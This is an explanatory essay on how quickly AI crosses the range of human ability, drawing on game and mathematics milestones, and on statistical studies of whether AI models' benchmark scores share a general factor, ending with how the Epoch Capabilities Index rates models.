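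The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compared AI to a train that "doesn't stop at Humanville Station". If AI moves along Yudkowsky's line at a steady pace, it will spend decades below the human level and then pass the whole human range in what looks like a sudden jump.

How quickly AI would cross the range of human ability depends on how wide that range is. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander imagines a scale on which chimpanzees score 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to get from 0 to 20 and continued at that rate of 4 points a year, it would need more than 37 years to get from 50 to 200. If Einstein scored 52 instead, as Yudkowsky's drawing suggests, AI would need six months to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

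### The case for a wide range

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, collected evidence that the human range is wide compared with the range of ability below it. *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both groups had already chosen their field and were probably better at it than most people, so the range in the whole population should be wider still. For most tasks, there are some people who cannot do them at all.

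AI Impacts concedes that differences in practice, motivation or unrelated skills could produce much of this variation. A tenfold difference in output also doesn't require a tenfold difference in any one ability. Suppose a discovery requires six steps and one scientist is 50 percent better than another at each of them. If the advantages multiply, the better scientist will produce about 11 times as much (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4).

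### The width depends on the measure

| Measure | Weak or middling performer | Best performer | Does the ratio mean anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed over 100 meters | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Speed over a mile | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Putnam score | 0 | 100 | No, a score of 0 only means the questions were too hard |
| Chess rating | 800 | 2882 | No, only the gap between ratings matters |
| IQ | 100 | 145 | No, test-makers fix the spread |

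The running figures are rough and come from AI Impacts. Speed has a true zero and equal units, so it makes sense to say that one runner is twice as fast as another. Even so, the human range of speeds is twice as wide over a mile as over 100 meters.

Chess ratings, called Elo ratings, come from wins and losses. If one player is rated d points below another, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

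1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9 percent of the points. A beginner rated 800 is 2,082 points below the highest human rating on record, and would be expected to score about one point in 160,000 games against a player with that rating. A contest can turn a small difference in performance into a lopsided result, so these scores may exaggerate the range of ability. If one sprinter averages 10.0 seconds and another 10.2, and each varies from race to race with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the first is only 2 percent faster but will win 92 percent of their races.

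IQ scores cannot show how wide the range of human ability is, because test makers set their spread by convention. If every difference between people shrank to a tenth of its present size, renorming the tests would give the scores the same spread they have now.

Time to learn would be a better measure, since hours have a true zero. Matthew Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), argues that the debate confuses competence with the ability to learn. The world chess champion has practiced for hours a day since early childhood, so his lead over a casual player is little evidence of how fast either of them learns. Barnett thinks that people with the same background and motivation learn new tasks at roughly similar rates, but AI Impacts says that some people have to work ten times harder than others to pass their high school classes. Neither gives measurements. The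 correlation between intelligence and school grades doesn't show who is right, because it would be the same whether the slowest pupil took twice as long as the fastest or twenty times as long.

Comparisons with animals have the same problem. Alexander looks at the encephalization quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Chimpanzees are closer to mice than to humans if you subtract the quotients (a gap of 2 against 5), but closer to humans if you divide them (a factor of 3 against 5).

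Yudkowsky's essay is about the distance between brain designs, which could be tiny among humans even if their performance varies a great deal. It therefore conflicts less with the AI Impacts evidence than it seems to. The remaining disagreement is about whether a small distance in design means that AI developers will need little work to get from the low end of the human range to the high end.

### Why similar brains can perform differently

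Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the similarity of human brains does not imply that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, although some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have faults such as a broken fuel tank. An afternoon of repairs could make one of them fast because it already contains nearly all the design work, but someone building a first car from scratch should not expect to make the same improvement in an afternoon. Similarly, the brain of a person who has just died closely resembles a living one, but AI did not quickly reach the human level after matching the abilities of a dead person.

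Harmful mutations could explain why people differ in ability. Every generation brings new ones, and natural selection removes some of the old ones. The balance between the two leaves a spread of ability in the population, however hard the human brain was to evolve. If so, the spread is very weak evidence about how fast AI will cross it.

This is a good objection to the inference from similar brains to fast progress, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. An AI system might also be like a broken rocket car, with most of the right design and one serious fault. Repairing that fault could move it through the human range quickly.

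Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and the AI Impacts data convincing and tried to reconcile them. He thought mutations could explain why people differ, but not why the differences seem so large beside the gap between a person and a mouse. He considered three other explanations:

- **People may use only a little of their brainpower on unnatural tasks.** Catching a ball takes difficult calculations that the brain does in milliseconds, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Chess may be like arithmetic, with a few people able to put much more of the brain to work on it. Alexander's own objection is driving, which uses vision and movement in a fairly natural way. At the time, self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.
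- **A machine at "human level" may be an average of very high and very low abilities.** A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but copes worse with ice or with animals on the road. Alexander was surprised that such averages should land inside the human range so often. One of his readers answered that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning, which seems right.
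- **Humans may be so far above other animals that even a small fraction of the distance is large.** This is the idea behind the scale on which Einstein scores 200. As a rough check, Alexander compared brain volumes, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters in a sample of 46 men and from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees.

Alexander says the largest and smallest human brains differ by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. By his figures, the difference among humans is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimeters compared with 550 to 775 between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. Brain size is also a poor guide to differences in ability between people. He infers from the third explanation that a wide human range would slow AI's passage through it, but would also mean that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short time. If so, intelligence may be easy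 to scale up once the basic design exists.

### How long AI took in games and other tasks

Past AI progress gives more direct evidence. All the systems in this table had a single purpose:

| Task | Start | End | Years | Part of the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Beginner to better than the best |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Beginner to about the best |
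| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Beginner to better than the best |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | Beginner to strong professional |
| Diagnosing eye disease | 1996 | 2016 | 20 | Just below expert to expert |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Untrained to trained |

The end date for chess is fairly secure. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, rather than 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because winning one match does not prove that a program is the stronger player. The start date is less certain, since it depends on a graph in a 1999 book that gives no source. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the leading program of 1984 had a rating of 1631. That is already above the average player's rating of about 1500, so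 chess programs took at least 22 years to get from average to best.

In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* counts this as the point at which programs finished crossing the human range, although Chinook never beat Tinsley.

Progress through the human range was sometimes uneven, as in Go. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but six months later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and a later version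 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played him. Programs took three decades to get from beginner level to the top of the human range, but they moved through the professional part of it quickly.

The last three rows cover only parts of the human range. Korzekwa (2020) treats DeepMind's win over a strong StarCraft professional as the end point, but that player was not the world's best, and the result depends on how fast the program is allowed to give commands. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives a figure of about ten years, but the systems that mark the start and end are twenty years apart. The first system already caught 88 percent of cases, more than the average specialist's 82 percent, but it also raised more false alarms.

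Labeling photographs is the best example of AI crossing the human range quickly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports a median error rate of 19 percent for five untrained people and a rate of 5.1 percent for the better of two trained annotators. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3 percent in 2012 to 4.5 percent in 2015. But few people have ever trained for this task, so the range that programs crossed in those three years may be only a small part of what people could do.

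Most of the well-documented cases are games, and records in other areas are patchy. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure crossing times in several areas, but its aim changed, partly because developers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody can say when those programs surpassed beginners.

Grace also pointed out that general AI might behave differently. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she reports that a chess program gains only 30 to 60 rating points each time its hardware doubles. From the relation between brain size and intelligence, she estimates very roughly that doubling a human brain would add about 300 points. The best human is about 1,400 points above an average player, a gap that would take 23 to 47 doublings to cross at the chess program's rate but fewer than five at the brain's. If an AI system improved with scale as brains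 might, it could cross the range much faster than chess programs did.

### From school mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis

General models crossed the human range in mathematics in a few years. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored better than 89 percent of people on the SAT, the American college entrance test, according to a note added to Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). In July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

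Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more than people have ever written in the language. The next day, independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers and confirmed that every step was valid.

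Three years and eight months passed between GPT-4's SAT score and the Riemann proof. Chess programs took at least six times as long to get from an average player's level to the top. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because the mathematical one involves several models, and a mathematician worked with the last of them. The proof also doesn't measure how a model compares with the best mathematicians at everything they do, such as choosing which questions to ask. But the best human mathematicians had failed to find a proof in more than a century and a half.

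### Did the prediction fail?

In 2025, before these proofs, a user of the social network X wrote that the drawing with its tiny gap had turned out to be completely wrong. By then, language models had been writing passable essays and code for years without matching the best people. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the distance was still less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

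Readers argued about what Yudkowsky had conceded in his reply. Some said that the 2008 essay was about how much room there is above Einstein, and that no language model had tested this. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the time AI takes to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. Others recalled that people in his circle used to expect this to take days, weeks or months, and said that many of their forecasts made sense only on that assumption.

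His defenders also argued that language models are a special case because they learn from text that people wrote. Training quickly brings them to the level of typical writers, but there is much less text by geniuses to learn from. On this view, the training data caused the slow stretch, not the distance between ordinary and exceptional minds. This could be true, but nobody offered the explanation in advance, and it makes the original forecast harder to test.

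AI's results in mathematics in 2026 somewhat support Yudkowsky's case. AI took some seventy years to reach his village-idiot level, then two and a half years, counting from GPT-4o, to get from there to the Riemann proof. AI did not cross the human range in days, but at least in mathematics, the crossing took much less time than reaching the bottom of the range, and it was far quicker than the record in board games suggested.

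### Does one scale order all tasks?

Both drawings put each mind at a single point on a line. If that were right, a system that beat 90 percent of people at one task would beat about 90 percent of people at every other task.

Suppose two mental tests correlate at 0.5 and someone scores three standard deviations above the mean on the first (the top 1 in 740). Their expected score on the second is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, at the 93rd percentile. For 95 percent of such people, the second score will be between the 42nd and 99.9th percentiles. A general factor this strong still allows large differences between a person's strengths and weaknesses, but it makes it very unlikely that someone at the top on one test will be at the bottom on the other.

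Single-purpose programs fail even this looser version. In 2006 Rybka was better than every human at chess but couldn't play Go at all, because it was built only for chess. General models are a fairer test, but GPT-4 also fit the looser version badly. In 2023 it beat 89 percent of people on the SAT and did as well on the bar exam and the entrance test for American law schools, yet Yudkowsky judged that AI didn't reach even the village idiot's overall level until 2024. That is a personal judgment, not a measurement, but a person with those exam results would hardly ever be judged so low.

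When AI crosses the human range depends on the task. Suppose successive models take three years to cross the range on each of ten tasks, but enter it on the last task 20 years after they do on the first. AI would then take 23 years to get from the bottom of the range on the first task to the top on the last, even though each crossing took only three.

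## Do AI models show a general factor of their own

Testing whether AI abilities tend to go together requires results from many models, not just one, such as GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers have therefore repeated Spearman's calculation with models in place of people and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI models, in place of mental tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, correlate the columns, and extract factors from the correlations. If all the correlations are positive, as they are for people, the models have a general factor.

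Like Spearman's g, this AI general factor describes why some models outscore others, but its size doesn't measure how capable any one model is. The method also doesn't depend on models thinking like people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon and colleagues, 2025) calls the analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

### Three factors in 2023, one in 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variance, and the researchers named them comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning.

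They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". But the three factors correlated with one another, at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22, so a single higher factor could sit above them, as g sits above Thurstone's abilities. By the formula from the four-test example, comprehension would load almost 1.0 on this higher factor, reasoning 0.51 and language modeling 0.43. All of these figures are rough because they come from only 29 language models. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, although a second statistical method grouped the tasks in much the same way.

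Burnell and colleagues also looked at instruction tuning, which is extra training in following a user's requests. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (r = 0.44) and lower on language modeling (r = −0.50), so the researchers suggested that a change that improves one ability might impair another. Their scores for individual models don't show such an exchange. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in four sizes, each with a tuned counterpart called InstructGPT:

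| Size | Language modeling, GPT-3 → InstructGPT | Reasoning, GPT-3 → InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | −0.51 → −4.00 | −0.57 → −0.54 |
| Babbage | −0.14 → −1.65 | −0.57 → −0.58 |
| Curie | 0.10 → −0.99 | −0.44 → −0.49 |
| Davinci (largest) | 0.13 → 0.45 | −0.02 → 3.11 |

The trade-off between language modeling and reasoning appears only when the correlation is calculated across all the models together. The three smaller models got worse at language modeling and no better at reasoning. The largest model improved greatly at reasoning, and its language modeling did not get worse.

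*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-copies. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, commonsense reasoning and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

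The researchers had expected four broad abilities underneath the general factor, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. That version produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor for reading and knowledge. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so for these AI models they are practically one test.

Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions, so its scores contain little of the random error that weakens correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But even the verbal tests on the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so neither explanation seems to account for the whole gap.

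Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence". Gignac had argued elsewhere that intelligence is the capacity to do novel tasks. The scores of a model trained on millions of pages of exam questions may reflect what it has learned, which psychologists would call achievement. The battery also had no good test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Krakauer says Ilić and Gignac decided in favor of achievement, but their article leaves the question open.

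### Epoch AI's second component

The research organization Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark can be predicted nearly as well from a coding benchmark as from another mathematics benchmark.

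Some of these correlations are calculated from as few as five models. They also depend on when the models were released. One of the benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that their order can differ between benchmarks.

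After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported a principal component analysis of AI models' benchmark scores. The first component had positive weights on the benchmarks and captured about half the variance. That is less than in the other studies, probably because the benchmarks were more varied, including video questions, computer games and office tasks as well as exams. Many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated them from the scores of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

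The second component was small, and only borderline significant compared with components from random data. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so it could equally have been named after OpenAI's models.

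### Krakauer's rise and fall of G

Krakauer asks how the general factor has changed over time. The full table has 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks, but 58 percent of its cells are empty. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects
- GSM8K, school arithmetic problems in words
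- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions

The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Because later models are better at nearly everything, Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date explained 47 to 72 percent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After this trend was removed, all ten correlations were still positive, and the first component accounted for 77 percent of the remaining variance.

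This result means that, compared with other models of its date, a model that is unusually good at competition mathematics also tends to be unusually good at programming, so progress over time cannot be the whole explanation for the general factor.

The title's claim that G rose and fell comes from splitting the models into four periods and analysing each one separately, using four of the benchmarks:

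| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, G peaked while every company was improving its models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data. It then fell as companies tried different approaches, particularly reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

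The last row is not evidence of this, because random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60 percent of the variance on average. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few to confirm a second factor, yet the abstract still gives 64 percent as the end of the decline.

The fall between the two middle periods, each with all five benchmarks and seven models, is better evidence. The first component's share of the variance went from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer attributes this to real differences in how companies built their models, but it would also happen if the later models were closer together in overall ability. For example, if general ability accounts for 90 percent of the variance on each of five benchmarks, the benchmarks correlate at 0.90 and the first component accounts for 92 percent of the variance. Halving the spread in general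 ability, with everything else unchanged, cuts the general variance to a quarter. The correlations then fall to 0.69 and the first component to 75 percent, even though the relation between the abilities is the same.

Something like this probably happened. The earlier period included both GPT-4 and Llama 2, the weakest of the 19 models. By 2024 the best models also scored close to full marks on some older benchmarks, which left less room for their scores to differ.

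### The trade-offs and the rotation

When Krakauer removes the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialization hidden by the general factor, in which getting better at one thing makes a model worse at another.

Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of subtracting an average. Suppose a student scores 80 in one exam and 70 in another. Subtracting the student's average of 75 leaves +5 and −5. The two remainders are equal and opposite for every student, so across a class they correlate at −1, even if the subjects are unrelated.

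The same thing happens in a weaker form with more tests. The first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weights, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average, and the five remainders nearly add up to zero. If they added up to exactly zero for every model, the variance of their sum would be zero too. With each remainder in standard units, that variance is made up of five variances of 1 and twenty copies of the average correlation r (ten pairs, each counted twice):

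5 + 20r = 0, so r = −0.25

Any five benchmarks with nearly equal weights would therefore give an average of −0.24, whether or not models trade one ability for another.

The arithmetic fixes only the average, so the variation around it could still be meaningful. MATH and GPQA Diamond remain positively correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer interprets these pairs as a reasoning group and an execution group. The same pairs also have the highest correlations after removing the time trend, which supports the grouping. However, the second component accounts for only 7 percent of the variance, less than the second component in randomly shuffled scores. And with the time trend removed, even the least similar pair, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, correlates at +0.47. Models that were ahead of their time on GSM8K therefore tended to be ahead on GPQA Diamond too, the opposite of what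 we would expect if being good at one came at the expense of the other.

When DeepSeek V3 joins the sample, the first component rotates by 6.4 degrees, which the paper calls its "most consequential result". Krakauer takes this as a sign that general intelligence in AI means something different after the arrival of reasoning models and tools. But two directions 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.994, so the component weights the benchmarks almost identically before and after the rotation. Dropping DeepSeek V3 from the complete sample moves the component by 5.6 degrees, so most of the rotation may be due to one unusual model.

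Krakauer concludes that AI is not heading towards artificial general intelligence, because its abilities are becoming less concentrated in one factor. This conflates two meanings of "general intelligence". Between the two middle periods, the first component shrank, but the models' average score rose from 59 to 80 percent. The models were becoming broadly more capable, which is what most people mean by progress towards general AI.

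### Larger studies that adjust for date or size

The best data so far come from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which uses a July 2026 leaderboard from the firm Artificial Analysis. The firm tests every model itself under the same conditions, whereas many of Krakauer's scores come from the models' developers. The main sample has 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks for agents. Some entries are the same model at different reasoning settings.

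Every correlation between benchmarks was positive, with an average of 0.79, and only one factor was larger than random data would produce. Zhu still extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Adjusting for release date lowered this to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the adjustment could have a large effect or none.

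*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also used scores from Artificial Analysis, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It too found a single factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead of date. Size here means the number of parameters, the numerical values set during training. On 19 difficult language and reasoning tasks, a standard factor analysis produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance and correlated with model size. Kearns argues that such factors, including those in the 2023 and 2024 studies, mostly reflect size.

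| Study | What the researcher removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

All three adjustments shrink the general factor, but none eliminates it. After removing the effect of size, the average correlation is still 0.48, about the same as in people. Size also explains less than Kearns's argument implies. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, it correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, accounting for 29 percent of the factor's variance.

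Kearns proposes a better statistical model, in which an AI model's size influences several abilities. The dominant factor then splits into three, with 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. But the statistical model also transforms the scores to allow for their flattening out near zero and full marks. A version with the transformation but without size gave almost the same three figures, so the transformation seems to have split the factor.

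Researchers disagree much more about how many further factors there are. Kearns kept five, and Zhu reports that *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number depends on the benchmarks and on the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors.

A more practical test is whether extra factors improve predictions. Zhu held out each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others. For the four benchmarks of paid work and agent tasks, a model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent. This improvement was small but statistically clear with the prediction methods that worked best, but with another kind of method, three factors predicted worse than the average. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not all of them.

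Mathematical ability may be among the abilities that the general factor doesn't fully capture. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated a separate ability for each of many academic subjects. Most were close to a single general ability, but high school and college mathematics and physics were among the furthest from it.

### Why models make a poor population

Spearman's method suits people because each person is a more or less separate case. AI models are less separate, partly because developers design new models to beat older ones on the same tests. This is one of several ways in which AI models differ from a human sample, and most of these differences make the general factor look stronger.

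The most obvious reason AI models would show a general factor is that later models are better at everything. A psychologist who tested a mixed group of five-year-olds and adults would find a very large g, because the adults would outscore the children on every test. Suppose that two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each generation of models, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. If the later generation scores 30 points higher on both, pooling the two generations in equal numbers produces a correlation of 0.69.

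Removing the time trend deals with this but may also remove too much. Zhu points out that later models have newer data and better training methods, so part of the trend is real improvement. The adjusted figures are best for comparing models of about the same age, which are usually the ones a customer is choosing between.

Many models are also closely related. Of the 29 models in the 2023 study, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies partly by comparing the models' names, which would miss renamed copies. Their median model had 7.24 billion parameters, about the size of Mistral 7B, a free model that many developers have adapted, so many of the 591 models were probably based on it. Hundreds of related models provide much less information than hundreds of independent ones, so the published error margins are likely to be too narrow.

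Similarities among one company's models can also be mistaken for an ability. If the company's models are good at operating computers and poor at vision, and several of them are in the sample, the analysis may produce a component that separates that company's models from the rest. Epoch's second component could be an example.

Krakauer notes that nearly all models, even unrelated ones, train on overlapping collections of text from the internet. A model trained on more of the web will score higher on both law and medicine, so the two scores will correlate across models even if each model stores and uses the two kinds of knowledge separately. This is close to Thomson's theory of bonds, with facts and patterns from the web in place of his mental elements.

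Finally, the benchmarks are not a fair sample of tasks. A benchmark on which all models get full marks, or all get zero, can't correlate with anything, so researchers replace it with one that separates current models. Companies then work to raise their scores on the benchmarks that customers watch. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks also get more attention when the top models do badly on them. If the analyses included more of these benchmarks than ones that get little attention, the sample would lean towards tasks that developers are about to work on.

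Shalizi complains that test publishers keep the tests that agree with older ones. Ilić and Gignac did something a little like this when they dropped some questions because models that did well on the rest of the test did no better on them than other models. This is normal practice in human testing and makes each test more reliable, but it also raises the correlations between tests.

### One underlying ability or many

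Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and every score rises with it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve every ability.

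A school with a large budget can hire a good teacher for every subject. Its pupils will outscore those of a poor school in French, chemistry and music, so the two schools' results will show a general factor. The budget produces this factor, even though better French teaching doesn't improve anyone's chemistry. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether a group of models has separate skills that improve together for a similar reason or one underlying ability, just as adults' test scores couldn't show whether Spearman's theory or Thomson's was right.

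AI history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and beat specialized programs at many language tasks they hadn't been trained for.

Epoch AI counts the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Williams reported that an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude a year later. General ability may have eventually carried over to mathematics, or Anthropic may have started to invest in it. We can't tell which without knowing how the company trained the model.

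Developers' spending is somewhat better evidence. They pay for training material for particular industries, which would be strange if improving one ability improved all the others equally. But training on this material might still improve other abilities a lot, so the spending only counts against the purest version of the deep world.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. The scores should follow it if the factor reflects a deep underlying ability, but not if it is contingent on which abilities developers chose to work on, since no developer would have worked on these tasks. The test is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

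Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology, including a version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Raven's matrices are among the best-known measures of g in people, but the models' scores on the picture version hardly correlated with their average on 11 standard benchmarks (r = 0.09). This is only weak evidence for the contingent world, because with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the models may have failed because they misread the pictures. The combined score for all three tests correlated at 0.86 with the benchmark average, as we would expect in the deep world.

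A controlled experiment would be more convincing than any new benchmark. A developer could train a copy of a model on a single narrow skill, then test both the copy and the original on unrelated tasks. Because the two would not differ in date, size, family or budget, any improvement on those tasks would have to come from the training. If the general factor is deep, the copy should improve on all of them, and most on the benchmarks with the highest loadings on the factor, whereas if it is contingent, the copy should improve only on the skill it practiced.

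## Can people and AI systems be placed on one scale

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so Epoch AI sums up each model in a single rating, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index covers only AI models, but its formula allows researchers to add people as test-takers, and at least one group has tried this.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models released years apart, which is difficult because a benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

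Their solution is similar to item response theory. It estimates how able the models are and how hard the benchmarks are at the same time:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve that turns a gap in chess ratings into an expected result. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above it 88 percent. With a slope of 3, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 95 percent. A steep benchmark therefore separates models of similar ability very well when they are near its difficulty, but it can't distinguish among models far above that level or among models far below it.

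Two models can be compared even if they did not take all the same tests. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 50 percent on test 1 and 27 percent on test 2. Test 2 must then be one unit harder than test 1. Model B has taken only test 2, where it scored 73 percent, so its ability is one unit above the difficulty of test 2 and two units above model A's ability. The formula predicts that model B would score 88 percent on test 1.

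With real data, nobody knows any of the three quantities in advance. A computer starts with every C and D at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Because all the values are fitted together, new results for one model can slightly change the ratings of models that nobody has retested.

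The scale's starting point and unit size are arbitrary, because adding 5 to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does halving every C and D while doubling the slopes. Someone has to fix two points, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling of water. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. The original paper, which used WinoGrande to fix the scale, put the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one of the paper's units is worth roughly 24 index points. The best models were improving by 0.55 of the paper's units a year, or about 13 index points.

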